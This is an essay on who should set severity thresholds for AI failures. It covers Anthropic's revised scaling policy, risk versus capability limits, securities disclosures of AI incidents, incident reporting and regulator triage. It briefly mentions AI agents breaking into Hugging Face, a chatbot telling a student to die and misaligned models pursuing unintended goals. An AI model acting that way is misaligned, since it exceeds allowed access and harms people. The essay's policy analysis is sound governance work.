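Anthropic has changed its limits too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Critics criticised the company for this in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that November. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the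 company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

Some of these changes may be improvements, since a threshold written in 2023 could easily be wrong. But a limit doesn't constrain a company much if the company can move it as its product approaches it. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by providing for outside reviews of its risk reports. A reviewer can expose a lenient rating, though Anthropic still decides what to do about it.

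### Limits on capability and limits on harm

Most thresholds in these frameworks describe what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call these capability thresholds and contrast them with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might prohibit releasing a model if the release would add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage.

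Older industries have such limits. A British nuclear plant may expose a member of the public to a risk of death of no more than one in 10,000 a year. The regulator considers a risk below one in a million a year broadly acceptable. In many industries, companies whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

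Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but they are only a rough guide to harm, which also depends on who uses the model and how well society has prepared. They are hardly a guide to everyday failures. A capability threshold applies when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, whereas the nurse gets a wrong dose because the model failed at something easy. A more capable model could cross more thresholds and still make fewer dosing errors.

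Koessler and colleagues give several arguments for limiting risk directly. Measuring risk in deaths or dollars lets a company compare very different dangers and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Setting the limit in advance stops the company from deciding, after seeing a bad result, that the risk was acceptable. The company also remains free to find the cheapest way to stay below the limit.

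The main argument against thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There is little data on past incidents, and the information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers and about society's weak points. A company that must stay below a threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Regulators could check the estimates, or separate experts could each estimate one of the steps that lead to a disaster, which would make the total harder to manipulate.

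For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set capability thresholds indirectly. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then works out how a model could cause that much harm, and sets the thresholds where the risk would become too high without further safeguards. They wrote in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was.

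Anthropic has since moved some way towards their position. In its August report, for instance, it argues that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) is low. But it states its main claims in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which are harder to hold a company to than a number.

### What companies tell investors

Disclosures required by US securities law are one way to check which AI harms companies consider important. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor, and they can face liability for misleading statements.

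Allmendinger and colleagues compared their 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check the company's filings from before and after the event.

| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
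|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents from November 2024 show the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the first type of risk but not the second.

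Across the whole sample, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this is because someone harmed by a faulty product can sue or stop buying it, while harm spread over the public rarely gives anyone a legal claim.

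Disclosure has improved overall. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, though, the share was still 96% from 2024 onwards.

The study tests what matters to investors, which depends only partly on severity. A hypothetical death that costs a company $10 million would equal 10% of annual sales for a firm that sells $100 million a year. For a firm that sells $400 billion, it would equal 0.0025%, and a reasonable investor might not care. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents. That didn't necessarily break the law, since each incident may have been too small to matter to Amazon's finances.

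The 50% that companies did disclose is also generous, because a vague warning counted as a match if it concerned the right type of risk. And the study leaves out companies that don't file with the Commission, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

### Deployers and the cost of reporting

Deployers know what checks they have in place and what a wrong answer would do, so they can set a strict threshold for one use and a loose one for another, much as software users can adjust a CVSS score to their own setting. They also tend to hear about problems first. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European poll of consumers who had reported trouble with a product. Of these, 81% had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency.

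But deployers can't look inside the model, so they can't easily tell whether an error was a fluke or will happen again. Reporting errors may also hurt them. A hospital that reports an overdose risks a lawsuit and bad publicity, while much of the benefit goes to other hospitals.

The securities study fits this worry. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 58% of incidents in which they had provided the AI system, but for only 24% of those in which they had merely deployed it. Concealment could explain the gap, but some deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, and a supplier can change its model without telling them.

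Aviation has gone furthest in removing the penalty for honest reporting. US pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to a scheme run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975.

A US railway programme modelled on it did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete too fiercely to share information readily, the harms cut across many industries, and the AI industry has almost no trade unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

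Such reports would be very informative if deployers sent them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A threshold that requires actual injury would therefore miss most of the evidence.

Wei and Heim also found that few reporting systems work well both for learning from incidents and for punishing negligence, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People report near misses more freely if nothing bad will happen to them, but a regulator that must punish negligence can't promise that. This suggests giving hospitals two reporting channels, a protected one with a low threshold for near misses and a compulsory one with a higher threshold for serious injuries.

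### Regulators and harm to outsiders

AI failures can harm people who had no say in adopting the system, such as patients whose hospital signed a contract with the developer, or residents who lose power because of their utility's software. A regulator can weigh these people's losses even if no customer or investor cares about them. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, because this is a judgement about what society should tolerate.

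Regulators can also make harm to outsiders expensive for companies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that such penalties would turn public harm into a financial risk that companies would have to disclose and would be more likely to manage.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of US states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. In those states, consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. The wording of the rules also mattered. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

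A vague threshold invites the same kind of evasion. When US rules on car defects were unclear, manufacturers told investigators that the faults weren't safety problems. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for those faults.

Regulators are slow, however, as the European Commission's overdue guidance on serious incidents shows. They also differ widely in how much risk they tolerate. In a comparison that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

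Setting limits separately for each sector causes another problem, because several reasonable limits can add up to an unreasonable total. The US space industry once had separate limits for three dangers during a rocket launch, each 30 in a million. It replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If three sector regulators each accepted a risk of 30 in a million from the same AI model, the total would be about 90 in a million, and nobody would have decided whether that was acceptable.

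A shared centre for reporting AI failures would spare a hospital from working out which authority to tell. The US Coast Guard runs a similar centre, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the right agency. The AI centre would also need to keep and compare reports to find faults that cross sectors.

### Which reports a regulator reads

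A regulator that receives more reports than it can investigate has to choose which ones to pursue, and that choice works as a second severity threshold. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a regulator in this position. Each month it received on average 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts. It could handle only about half the workload.

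They compared four ways of choosing. The authority could take reports in order of arrival, pick them at random, start with the highest priority, or balance priority against variety. The priority score combined how easily people could run into a problem with how much damage it might do:

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

Suppose a privacy flaw that almost anyone could encounter has an accessibility of 0.8 and potential damage of 100. Its score is ln(81), or 4.4. An obscure security flaw with an accessibility of 0.2 and potential damage of 1,000 scores ln(201), or 5.3, so the authority would handle the security flaw first.

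| How the authority chose | Average potential damage of the reports it handled |
|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 |
| At random | 205 |
| Priority and variety | 458 |
| Highest priority | 559 |

Choosing by priority therefore directed attention to much more dangerous problems, but it also favoured reports from experts. In a further simulation, each group reported more when the authority dealt with its reports and less when it didn't, so experts became more active and ordinary users gave up. Security problems became rarer, while problems with content moderation and users' everyday experience returned.

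Much of this result follows from Cebrian and colleagues' assumptions. They gave expert reports far higher potential damage than users' reports, and they assumed that experts never report privacy problems, misinformation or bias. The simulation shows how a sensible rule could exclude a source of information, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

They also tried the method on about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content, basing potential damage on the output of software that detects toxic language. A politely worded answer that recommends an overdose would get a very low score, so an authority using this software would rank the nurse's report near the bottom. The priority score is also calculated separately for each report, so a thousand reports of missing allergies could all rank below one unusual security flaw.

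### What two groups of experts think

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set the thresholds. They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone rated every statement.

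| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies should both set them | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds them | 1.28 |
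| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |

The experts clearly rejected leaving the decision to developers. Their support for panels is less informative, because a panel can include everyone and the statement did not specify who would make the final decision. Their average response was almost exactly neutral on a more specific division of responsibility, in which governments might set outer limits and companies the individual thresholds.

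Schuett and colleagues did not offer deployers as a separate option. Their survey was about advanced AI in general, and participants may have thought of bioweapons more often than hospital notes. In a public consultation alongside the survey, 14 of the 45 participants suggested thresholds based on where a system is used or how many people it reaches.

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for dealing with each of 24 risks, which is a broader question than who should set the thresholds. They used a scale from 1 to 5, in three rounds from September to November 2025. After each round they saw the others' anonymous ratings and reasons, and could change their own ratings.

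Developers of general-purpose models received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, rated as a single group, scored about as high. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Deployers came in between, with moderate to high responsibility for many of the risks.

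These ratings don't settle who should set thresholds, because each one combined who can deal with a risk, who ought to, and who contributes to the harm. A developer can be highly responsible for repairing a fault without being the right party to decide how serious it is. The study also concentrated on very large harms, and argues that deployers would often act too late or on too small a scale to deal with them. That argument is convincing for a cyberattack but much less so for a wrong dose, which a nurse can stop at the bedside.

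### Dividing the work

Mixed arrangements differ in who writes the severity scale, who applies it and who has to act.

| Arrangement | Who writes the scale | Who rates | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Anthropic, with some outside review | Anthropic |
| Koessler and colleagues' proposal | Ideally a regulator, for now the developer | The developer, with checks by a regulator | The developer, with a possible veto for its board or a regulator |
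| The most popular answers in Schuett and colleagues' survey | A panel of stakeholders | Accredited third parties | The developer |
| CVSS for software flaws | An industry body | The software's maker, then the user | Both |

Only the last gives the deployer a say in the rating. The other three come from work on catastrophic risks, where leaving the deployer out makes some sense. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no deployer to ask. Koessler and colleagues think limits on developers are especially justified when a single event could do large-scale harm and no company further down the chain could be held accountable. In such cases a regulator should write the scale, and someone other than the developer should check the rating.

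Everyday failures need a different division, because no single party has all the numbers. Suppose a health regulator decides that a hospital's AI tool may cause no more than one uncaught dangerous dosing error a year, on average. A hospital uses the tool 1.2 million times a year and its nurses catch 90% of the errors. The model can then make ten dangerous errors a year, or one in 120,000 uses. At a second hospital with the same number of uses, nurses catch only half, so the model can make just two, or one in 600,000. (All these figures are invented.)

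A developer whose model makes one such error in 200,000 uses could supply the first hospital but not the second, unless the second improved its checks. The regulator decides what is acceptable, the hospitals provide the facts about their wards, and the developer provides the error rate. The developer is best placed to measure that rate, because showing with 95% confidence that it is no higher than one in 200,000 would take about 600,000 test answers with no dangerous errors, far more than a hospital could check by hand.

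The parties will still disagree about particular failures. A hospital may call a missing allergy severe when the developer calls it minor. The higher rating could stand until a regulator or independent reviewer has looked at the case. Some hospitals would then exaggerate to get faster repairs, so hospitals should have to describe what happened to the patient, or what would have happened if nobody had noticed the error.

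Stopping use needs less agreement. A hospital should be free to switch the tool off on its own wards even if the developer disagrees, since the hospital bears most of the consequences of a wrong decision. Withdrawing the model everywhere calls for evidence from more than one hospital.
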